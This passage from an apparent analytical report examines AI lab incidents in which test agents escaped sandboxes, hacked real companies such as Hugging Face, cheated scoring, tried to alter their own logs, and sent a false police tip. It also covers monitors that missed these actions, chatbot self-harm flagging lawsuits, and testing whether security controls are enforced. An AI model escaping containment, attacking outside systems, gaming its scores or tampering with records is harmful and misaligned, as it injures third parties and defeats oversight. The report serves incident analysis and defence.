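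An earlier page would not have been enough by itself, since staff let the run continue after an alert two weeks before the breach. The new rule for responding to pages may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can determine conclusively within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. The alert on June 27 was correct, so a team following this rule would have stopped the run.

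OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, which makes about an hour in total. Agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first obtaining data from one of its servers. They then took more than 11 hours to run their first command there, and up to 13 more to gain administrator access to several groups of servers. A response within an hour would have been too late to keep the first credentials secret, but early enough to prevent most of the later damage.

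OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the activity too. This is hardly surprising for the classifiers, which are built to detect hacking, because the agents were instructed to hack. The classifiers would probably also have flagged agents that stayed in the sandbox. They would have ended the test if they were in enforcing mode, and they could not have shown which agents had left the sandbox if they were in detection-only mode.

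Two other production safeguards are more relevant. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has an auto-review mode, in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried. The Codex harness and its standard instructions cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level.

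Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Cutting the number of attackers a hundredfold, to seven, might not have been enough to stop the attack, because a single agent found the credentials and devised a way to extract data that hundreds of others then copied. But that agent might have got much less far with only six helpers.

### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

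OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which a model had broken into real systems. These made up three incidents, all in test environments built by Irregular, an outside company. Claude's prompts described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

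In a September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. In each case the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data |
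| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then got into a security company's systems |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

In the July incidents at OpenAI, agents had to defeat a sandbox, but Claude didn't have to defeat anything. Checking the connection before each test would have found the fault.

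Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It does not give the sample size. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance. A live monitor would have had plenty of time to stop the attacks, since each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

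Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had detected the intrusion.

As of July, Anthropic had searched 141,006 records, but this first search missed a set of transcripts with internet access. The company discovered the January incident only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to look for signs of internet access and passing 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

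In July, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. It later tested several controls on the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitor that blocks actions | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Classifiers on Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Claude Code's auto-mode classifier | Would have blocked two of the three |
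| New monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident |

The miss in the last row matters most, because Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and judged that the actions did no real harm. The models that OpenAI's monitor checked, by contrast, wrote openly about cheating. A monitor that relies on a model's account of its situation can fail when that account is wrong, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

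### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents mainly as operational failures and less as failures of alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). In its view, Claude had followed its instructions and had reasonably mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that alignment had also failed. It found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

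The change came largely from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and altered what it saw. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 behaved better, attacking much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

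In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic partly because the internal research model had stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. But the same model continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Anthropic also regrets relying so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

Newer models behave better, but not well enough to replace a sandbox. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is consistent with its revised view, because the open connection made the incidents possible and the models' training did not stop them from using it.

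#### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

Some of the models' behaviour may stem from warnings that staff dismissed during training. Models learn by attempting tasks in training environments, and a badly built environment can reward them for cheating. Anthropic's automated monitors flag such environments for people to check. In some cases, reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

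The reviewers were under pressure because, by the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Most of the problems were fixable, so it was risky for a reviewer to treat flags as noise.

To test the effect of flawed environments, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, and it misbehaved more than the version from before the training. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the real incidents but has not identified a single cause. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

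### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious behaviour. In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw or worked around a restriction to reach data, and in another it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal.

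On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a page about the murder. In the tip, it claimed to recall seeing someone matching the description in the area, although the page didn't describe the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it.

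Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms and, as with most of the written rules Yan examined, no technical control covered what they left out. A harness that blocked all form submissions would have stopped the tip, however the model interpreted "destructive".

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Almost three weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced the results of its search of 481 million transcripts, but that search looked for much more serious events. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

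The classifiers on released models might not have helped here. They screen for work such as writing malware, which a short message to the police doesn't resemble. Anthropic was running a web-browsing exercise, not a hacking test, so the need to measure dangerous abilities doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring it.

### Removing a block and removing a monitor

The laboratories have a strong case for turning off safeguards that would change a test's result. A classifier that blocks a model from hacking, for example, would make a test of hacking useless. But that case doesn't cover a monitor that records what the model does and alerts a person, because the monitor doesn't affect the score.

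OpenAI ran its test with neither classifiers nor a reasoning monitor. When it disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" because the test was meant to measure cyber abilities. That is a good reason to remove the classifiers, but it doesn't explain why nobody was using a reasoning monitor on the research runs.

Leaving the production classifiers in detection-only mode would not have solved the problem, because they would have flagged most of the test. The monitor needs information about which systems are part of the test. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors this information and to end a run when the model goes outside its permitted scope.

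A laboratory can also block some actions and still measure a model's abilities if it blocks only attempts to leave the test environment. Anthropic's new classifier stops attempts to escape but lets a model attack its assigned target. Mistakes by such a classifier would usually have little effect on the score. If it wrongly ended 2% of runs at random, a model that should have scored 60% would score 58.8%, compared with 3% in the earlier example with production classifiers on.

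Letting agents escape spoils the measurement. ExploitGym is meant to test whether a model can exploit a flaw by itself, but the agents went to Hugging Face largely to find answers or learn how to fool the scoring system. OpenAI would have learned little about that ability from a high score obtained this way.

Some tests need internet access, so they cannot run in a sealed sandbox. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. A live monitor matters more in such tests, because it may be the only control that can stop the model from attacking someone outside the exercise.

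The laboratory gets the measurement, but the risk also falls on others who never agreed to it, including organisations such as Hugging Face that have to deal with the intrusion. A laboratory that considers only its own losses will spend too little on containment, like the web team that bears only part of the losses from a breach.

### The fixes and who has checked them

Both companies have added controls at several points, so that a mistake in one control is less likely to expose outsiders. OpenAI is restricting network access from its research systems and running high-risk work in stronger sandboxes. It is extending its reasoning monitor and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It is also working on software that would end a test automatically if paged staff did not respond, since they may be asleep or doubt the alert.

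Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new classifier blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests and found no escapes from its own sandboxes, but found configuration mistakes that models had used. It is still fixing those mistakes.

Anthropic now requires outside testers who use its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed. They should also confirm that each task is solvable. Anthropic also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the connection, although a model can ignore it.

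In its October post, Anthropic said it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Unlike the other measures, this one doesn't depend on a monitor detecting harm, but it rules out realistic tests of web browsing.

The companies mention few outside checks of these measures:

| Measure | Outside check mentioned |
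|---|---|
| OpenAI: repairs to the package service | Its maker, JFrog, helped reproduce the flaws and validate the patches |
| OpenAI: stronger sandboxes and network limits | None |
| OpenAI: wider reasoning monitoring | METR has estimated what share of some agent traffic is eligible |
| OpenAI: pause after 30 minutes of doubt | None |
| Anthropic: live classifier against escapes | None |
| Anthropic: rules for outside testers | None |
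| Anthropic: no live internet in internal evaluations | None |

OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings about the incident. CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's side of the investigation, so its validation is weaker evidence than a check by someone with no stake in the result.

The METR and Redwood investigators, who took no payment from OpenAI, confirmed important parts of its account, including that agents coordinated to cheat and that hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, but the investigators saw no successful change to the original transcripts, which is reassuring for anyone who relies on monitors that read them.

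However, their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims, so they did not verify OpenAI's findings about what its monitor and production safeguards would have done. Nearly all the data covered July 7 to 13, which leaves out the alerts on June 27 and July 5 and the decision to let the first run continue.

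The investigation was also short. METR (2026) describes an initial two-day visit, after which OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to let them in or publish its own findings in such detail. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations that establish, among other things, which safeguards were active during an incident.

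Anthropic has agreed to a broader investigation of its four incidents. METR may examine transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

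## AI products that flagged a danger, and what followed

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their tests without the safeguards used on released products. But a product with its safeguards on can detect a danger and let it continue. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his ChatGPT messages for self-harm and never stopped a conversation. OpenAI also flagged and banned another person's account but didn't tell the police, and eight months later that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In both cases the main failure seems to have come after the flag.

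### Four decisions after a flag

A company that monitors conversations has to make four decisions:

1. What the classifier detects, including how high a message must score to count as a flag.
2. What the product does at once, such as showing a helpline number, refusing to answer or ending the conversation.
3. When a person looks at the conversation.
4. When the company tells someone outside, such as a parent or the police.

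Each decision needs its own threshold. The first threshold can be low because a flag alone has little effect on the user, but the fourth should be much higher because a mistaken call to the police can do real harm. If a flag leads to none of the last three decisions, the classifier is in detection-only mode.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Raine started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and died on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation software gave every message and image a probability of containing self-harm. They allege these results:

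| Measure | Alleged number |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages with a score above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages with a score above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week in December 2024 | 2–3 |
| Flagged messages per week by April 2025 | more than 20 |

If these numbers are right, even a product that acted only on scores above 90% would have had 23 chances to intervene. But the last photograph Raine sent, which showed preparations for his suicide, allegedly scored 0%. Even in enforcing mode, a control that checked each message or image separately would have missed the most urgent item. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could also have looked for patterns across whole conversations.

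The lawyers don't explain how they obtained the scores. They allege that the software produced the scores as Raine was writing, but OpenAI also offers a moderation tool to developers, so the lawyers may have run his messages through it afterwards. In that case the scores would show what the classifier could detect, but not what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time.

ChatGPT's immediate response depended largely on its instructions. The lawyers allege that until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required it to refuse self-harm content. OpenAI then instructed it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood", and not to encourage self-harm or quit the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. ChatGPT still refused to reproduce copyrighted books, so the lawyers argue that OpenAI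 knew how to block requests when it wanted to.

The lawyers also allege that OpenAI could have sent Raine's messages to a human reviewer but chose not to use human review for conversations about suicide. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reports that ChatGPT could not alert other people to an imminent risk of self-harm. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people*.

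#### OpenAI's answer

In November 2025, OpenAI responded in court that Raine's death was "not caused by ChatGPT". Its two main arguments, according to Claims Journal (2025), were that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed misuse of the product, according to an NBC account of the filing that LexisNexis quotes.

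Both sides could be right about what ChatGPT did, since it could have recommended help more than 100 times without ever ending a conversation. According to Fortune (2025), the family claims that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. It is harder to decide whether a product should keep repeating advice that isn't working while otherwise continuing the conversation.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which helps the family's case. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline at first but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. The family's lawyers also cite OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o, the model Raine used. It scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests but 73.5% in longer conversations.

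#### The case in late 2026

The Superior Court of California has combined Raine's case with similar ones. By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 of them in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for a defective design even if it was careful, so a central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI does.

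In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number of cases could reach 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. Nine states have also sued OpenAI in their own courts, eight of them in October. The October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

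### What ChatGPT does now after a self-harm flag

OpenAI has since added human review and ways to alert people outside the company, but ChatGPT itself still tries to keep helping the user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes steps that don't end the conversation: showing local crisis resources, encouraging the user to contact a professional or someone they trust, and pointing to emergency services in the most serious cases.

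Parents can link their account to their teenager's. They can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or push notification if its software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

Adults who use ChatGPT can name a trusted contact. According to OpenAI, if the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case and decides whether to send the notice. OpenAI warns in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that the feature is not an emergency service.

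Both features are opt-in. The parent has to link the accounts, or the user has to choose a contact, who must accept within a week. Most people keep the default settings, so OpenAI probably has nobody to notify for many of the users its software flags. Isolated people may also be the least likely to have someone to name.

One of the newer lawsuits concerns a death in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allegedly told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March, and it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. His father told reporters that the family had not been worried about ChatGPT, and parents who aren't worried have little reason to link their accounts to use the controls.

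### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. About 25 people were injured. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without referring her to the police.

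OpenAI's software had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. She added that OpenAI looks for warning signs of violence while protecting the privacy of the vast majority, who use its tools responsibly.

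The imminence test is hard to meet from a chat history alone. People can plan violence without telling a chatbot whom, how or when they will attack, and a threat with no date may still be serious.

Employees disagreed about the referral at the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by CGTN (2026). Victims and their families have since sued. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes 30 complaints filed in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the user a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved, and denied that public relations played any part. In his statement to Bond, he did not address whether the investigators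 recommended a referral.

After OpenAI banned the attacker, she opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but it discovered the account only after her name became public. A ban also does nothing about a danger outside the product, and it can make that danger harder for the company to see.

#### Canada's response and the new threshold

Four Canadian ministers, including those for AI, justice and public safety, met with OpenAI on February 24. They told the company that no community should have to go through such a tragedy, and asked for a direct point of contact between OpenAI and Canadian police.

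Two days later, OpenAI agreed to set up that contact. It also promised to get better at finding banned users who return and to periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to detect potential violence. Its referral criteria no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned in June 2025. Altman later apologised to the community for not alerting the police.

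OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so the new threshold may have been in force before the shooting. If so, rechecking accounts banned under the old threshold could have led to a referral in time. Like Amazon's and Snowflake's new defaults, a better threshold doesn't help with existing cases unless someone goes back to them.

A referral might not have prevented the shooting. The police would have had months to investigate, but apparently no date or specific plan to act on.

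The two cases failed at different points:

| Decision | Raine, as alleged | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifier detects | Flagged hundreds of messages but missed the last photograph | Flagged the first account; OpenAI missed the second |
| What the product does at once | Too weak | Unclear; the ban followed human review |
| When a person looks | Missing | In place |
| When someone outside is told | Missing | Threshold too high, by OpenAI's later standard |

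### Why not act on every flag?

After Raine's death, his parents asked the court to make ChatGPT end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Even a very accurate classifier for such conversations would make an enormous number of mistakes, because ChatGPT has so many users.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this amounts to about 1.2 million people a week.

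Raine's lawyers cite OpenAI documentation that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. This sounds better than it is. A classifier that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85% of users, because only 0.15% show the signs. Suppose, more generously, that the tool is right 99.8% of the time both for users who show the signs and for users who don't. In one week:

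| | Users who show signs | Users who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 1,198,000 | about 1,598,000 |
| Not flagged | about 2,400 | about 797 million |

Only 43% of the flagged users would have shown the signs. Spending five minutes on each of the 2.8 million flagged users would take about 5,800 full-time reviewers, who would be at risk of alarm fatigue. A team of 50 could check less than 1% of the cases. OpenAI's "small team" must therefore see only cases well above the software's initial flagging threshold.

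The example makes the classifier look better than it is, because the classifier scores individual messages and most people write more than one. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless messages, someone who wrote 100 harmless messages in a week would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

Requiring several flags would reduce false alarms. If the mistakes were independent, only about two in a million of these users would get five or more false flags in a week. They aren't independent, though, since a novelist writing about suicide could set off the classifier all week. Heavy users also need a higher threshold. The lawyers allege that Raine and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, and at that volume the same error rate would produce about nine false flags a week. Still, the alleged rise from two or three flags a week to more than 20 would have been a good reason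 for a person to review the conversations.

#### Matching the response to the evidence

The right response to a doubtful flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Showing a helpline number to 1.6 million people who don't need it is a small nuisance. Ending their conversations would be worse, and ending conversations could also harm some of the people the classifier flagged correctly. Someone in distress at night may have nobody else to talk to, and may feel rejected if the chatbot stops responding. This is a serious argument for OpenAI's decision to have ChatGPT keep responding.

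ChatGPT can refuse to discuss methods while it keeps encouraging the user to contact someone and asks a reviewer to look at the conversation. The harm of abandoning someone in distress is a good reason not to end the conversation, but a poor reason not to block particular answers.

Calling the police requires much stronger evidence. Suppose one in 1,000 people who show signs would come to serious harm that week, and a police visit would prevent it. If OpenAI called the police about every flagged user, officers would make about 2,300 other visits for each one that prevented harm. An unexpected visit can frighten someone in crisis, and encounters with armed officers sometimes turn violent. People who knew a chatbot might report them would also be less open with it, so the software would detect fewer of those at risk.

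On threats to others, OpenAI similarly points out that people ask about violence because of the news, history or fiction, and that software can miss their intent, so trained staff assess flagged accounts before deciding what to do.

These arguments are much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case, because a person had already reviewed the account and OpenAI had judged it serious enough to ban. At that stage, OpenAI was choosing which of a much smaller number of reviewed accounts to refer, not whether to ignore or report millions of automated flags.

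Even among those accounts, many users would probably never have hurt anyone, and the public knows about this one because of what its owner did later. To judge the new threshold, outsiders would need to know how many accounts OpenAI bans for planning violence, how many it refers to the police, and what the police find. In February, OpenAI committed to being transparent about its police reports. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should have to report violent threats, because the only people now examining the safety systems are those who make money from them.

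## How to establish that a control is on

The best evidence that a control is on is that it has just blocked something it should block. Inventories, settings pages and comparisons between servers can look right while the control stops nothing. Outside rules can get controls switched on, at least when they require enforcing mode and someone can check. After the US government ordered its agencies to reject forged email, the share of agency domains doing so rose from under 10% to about 74% in a year. Google and Yahoo later accepted email policies that only monitor, and the share of policies that enforce anything barely changed. The main AI rules require safeguards, but none clearly requires proof that a safeguard is on wherever the model runs.

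### What each kind of check proves

An inventory entry proves that somebody bought or installed the control, but not that it is on. Equifax's inspection device could have passed an inventory check throughout the months when its certificate had expired. The inventory is still necessary because nobody can check a server they don't know about.

Reading the setting is stronger evidence, since it can reveal that a web application firewall is in detection-only mode. Products like Trend Micro's have more than one setting to check. Even a correct setting shows only what the software is supposed to do. The device at Equifax may have been set correctly, but it could not read the traffic.

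A company can go further and compare every instance with a declared configuration, a machine-readable record of what each instance should be running. This comparison would have exposed the server that Knight Capital's technician missed. But it finds only departures from the record. If the record itself puts the WAF in detection-only mode, all 200 servers can match it and block nothing.

Packaging controls together helps instances start with the same controls. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) presents a harness for AI coding agents that installs a set of controls with one command. In a suite of 23 basic tests, the controls worked as well as they did when installed separately on commercial agents. A common package doesn't prevent an instance's configuration from drifting after installation.

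The strongest check is to send a harmless event that the control must block. Antivirus products have long had one, the EICAR test file, a short piece of harmless text that they treat as if it were a virus. A good test has several steps:

1. Send the event by the same route that real activity takes.
2. Check at the destination that it did not arrive, because a log entry alone doesn't prove that the control blocked it.
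3. If the control relies on alarms, time how long it takes somebody to respond.
4. Send an ordinary event and check that it gets through, since a control that blocks everything would pass the other steps.
5. Repeat the test on every instance, on a schedule and after each change.

A test result applies only to the rule, instance and moment tested, so testing a sample of servers can easily miss the few that are unprotected. Blocking a familiar test file also doesn't prove that a scanner would recognise a new virus.

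AI controls need to be tested more times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Gore found that this variation produced inconsistent security results. A guardrail that works only half the time has a 50% chance of passing one test, but only about a 0.1% chance of passing ten in a row.

The table shows which checks would find some of the failures from earlier sections:

| Failure | Inventory | Setting | Comparison of all instances | Test event |
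|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAF left in detection-only mode | No | Yes | Yes, if the record requires enforcing mode | Yes |
| One listed server missed in an update | No | Only on that server | Yes | Only on that server |
| Expired certificate stops inspection | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Server missing from the inventory | No | No | No | Only if the tester finds the server |

Of these checks, only a test event reliably finds the expired certificate, but a comparison is better at finding one odd server among hundreds, so a company with many servers needs both.

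### Testing a control before measuring it

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) describes software that measures which of an AI agent's actions a control checks, and that has a test of this kind built in. The software first triggers an action the control's policy must deny. It starts measuring only after the control has refused the action and a record of the refusal has arrived. Without this step, a control that was still starting up could appear to miss actions it normally checks.

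The software then makes the agent's harness carry out 15 fixed actions, with no AI model choosing them. A separate sensor monitors the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles files, programs and network connections. The control's own log is not sufficient evidence. If it lists an action as denied, the sensor must confirm that the action never happened.

In one setup, the harness checked permissions and a gateway inspected requests to outside tools. Together they checked all seven tool requests. The other eight actions, such as writing files and opening network connections, took effect in every run without either control evaluating them.

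ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the seven tool requests. Combining the two setups could therefore cover 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues tested them separately. ActPlane also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions they tried. An inventory could have listed it as installed on those machines too.

A broader analysis of designs identified 15 paths by which an agent can act, such as calling a tool or leaving a program running in the background. Five of these paths bypass every design that works outside the kernel, so adding another control outside the kernel would not cover them. With a basic gateway, only one of the 15 paths is certain to be checked. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use designs with narrow coverage.

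Agents may use some paths far more often than others, so the share of their actions that escape control may not be a third. The test runs also covered only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the rest come from analysing the designs. A checked action can still be harmful if a badly written policy allows it, so the measurements are good evidence of coverage but little evidence of how well a control makes decisions.

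### Moving from a trial to enforcement

If a test finds a control in detection-only mode, somebody still has to decide when it will start blocking. A company can record the trial's owner and end date in the declared configuration:

| Part of the WAF | Mode | Owner | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise rules | Enforcing | Web manager | Monthly test |
| Other rules | Detection-only | Web manager | Enforcing from March 31 unless the owner renews the trial |
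| Rules exempted for one supplier | Off on one server | Purchasing manager | Back on after 30 days |

The software that looks for drift can then report an overdue trial like any other departure from the record. Listing rules separately also lets the company enforce the precise rules while it works on the rest.

Automatic rollback makes enforcement less risky by returning a rule to detection-only mode when it seems to be causing damage. But a badly chosen trigger can turn off protection during an attack. Suppose the precise rules normally block 80 requests a day, and the company sets them to stop blocking if that number reaches 800. An attacker who sent 10,000 requests would turn off the protection. A fall in completed payments would be a better trigger because it measures harm to customers.

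A rollback should affect as little as possible. During Cloudflare's 2019 outage, staff switched off the whole web application firewall although only one rule was at fault. Each rollback also needs an owner and an end date so that it doesn't become permanent.

### Two rules about forged email

DMARC is an email standard that provides an unusually good test of whether rules bring controls into force. It lets the owner of a domain, such as dhs.gov, tell other mail servers how to treat messages that falsely claim to come from it. The receiving server checks whether the message came from an approved server or carries a valid digital signature. At least one of these must pass and match the domain in the sender's address. If neither does, the server consults the owner's policy:

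| Policy | What the owner asks the receiving server to do |
|---|---|
| p=none | Nothing special, though it can send the owner reports |
| p=quarantine | Put the message in the junk folder |
| p=reject | Refuse the message |

DMARC is in detection-only mode when a domain's policy is set to p=none. Anyone can look up that policy, as with Content Security Policy, so researchers don't have to rely on surveys.

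In October 2017, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian federal agencies to adopt DMARC. CISA's *BOD 18-01*, which contains the order, describes p=none as a "temporary policy setting". Agencies had 90 days to publish at least that policy, with an address for reports, and one year to move to p=reject. They had to report their progress every 30 days, and DHS also scanned their domains.

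Google's *Email sender guidelines* are less strict. Since February 2024, anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts has needed a DMARC policy, but it "can be set to none". Yahoo introduced a similar rule. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft adopted the same minimum in May 2025, although Microsoft recommends p=reject.

The table compares the results. The federal figures come from Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018). The others are based on counts of the 1.8 million most visited domains in EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026). Both companies sell email security.

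| | Federal domains, October 2017 → October 2018 | Most visited domains, 2023 → early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that the rule demands | p=reject within a year | p=none is enough |
| Domains with DMARC | 18% → 85% | 29% → 52% |
| Domains that enforce it | under 10% → at least 74% | 13% → 23% |
| Enforcing share of domains with DMARC | under 56% → about 87% | 44.5% → 43.9% |

The federal row for enforcement counts only p=reject, while the figures for the most visited domains also include p=quarantine.

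#### How much the federal order achieved

The federal increase is large even by less favourable counts. The 74% figure represents 851 of the 1,144 domains that one security company monitored (SecurityWeek, 2018). Another company, Valimail, found that compliance had risen from 4% to just over half (Axios, *Many government agencies miss email security deadline*, 2018).

Valimail also found much higher compliance among domains that send no email. These domains are easy to protect because they have no genuine messages that could be blocked by mistake. They are still worth protecting, since a forger can send email from a government domain that the government never uses for email.

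Few agencies fully complied with the order. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) reports scans from May 2019 showing that agencies had completed between 83% and 99% of each email and web requirement. But only six of 83 agencies met all the requirements on all their domains. Since the previous October, three agencies had reached full compliance and three others had lost it.

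That low number covers other things besides DMARC. For example, more than 50 agencies used email providers that did not let them turn off an outdated form of encryption. The number also reflects how hard it is to get every instance right, since one agency had 262 email domains and 2,848 web hosts.

Of the five DHS orders that GAO examined, DHS verified compliance with two by scanning and relied on agencies' own reports for the other three, partly because its scans could not detect devices inside the agencies' networks. In *The Coverage Gap*, Mellafe (2026) compares Chile's cybersecurity rules with those of other countries and argues that regulation needs technical standards that outsiders can verify. DMARC suits such standards well because its setting is public.

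#### What the 2024 rules changed

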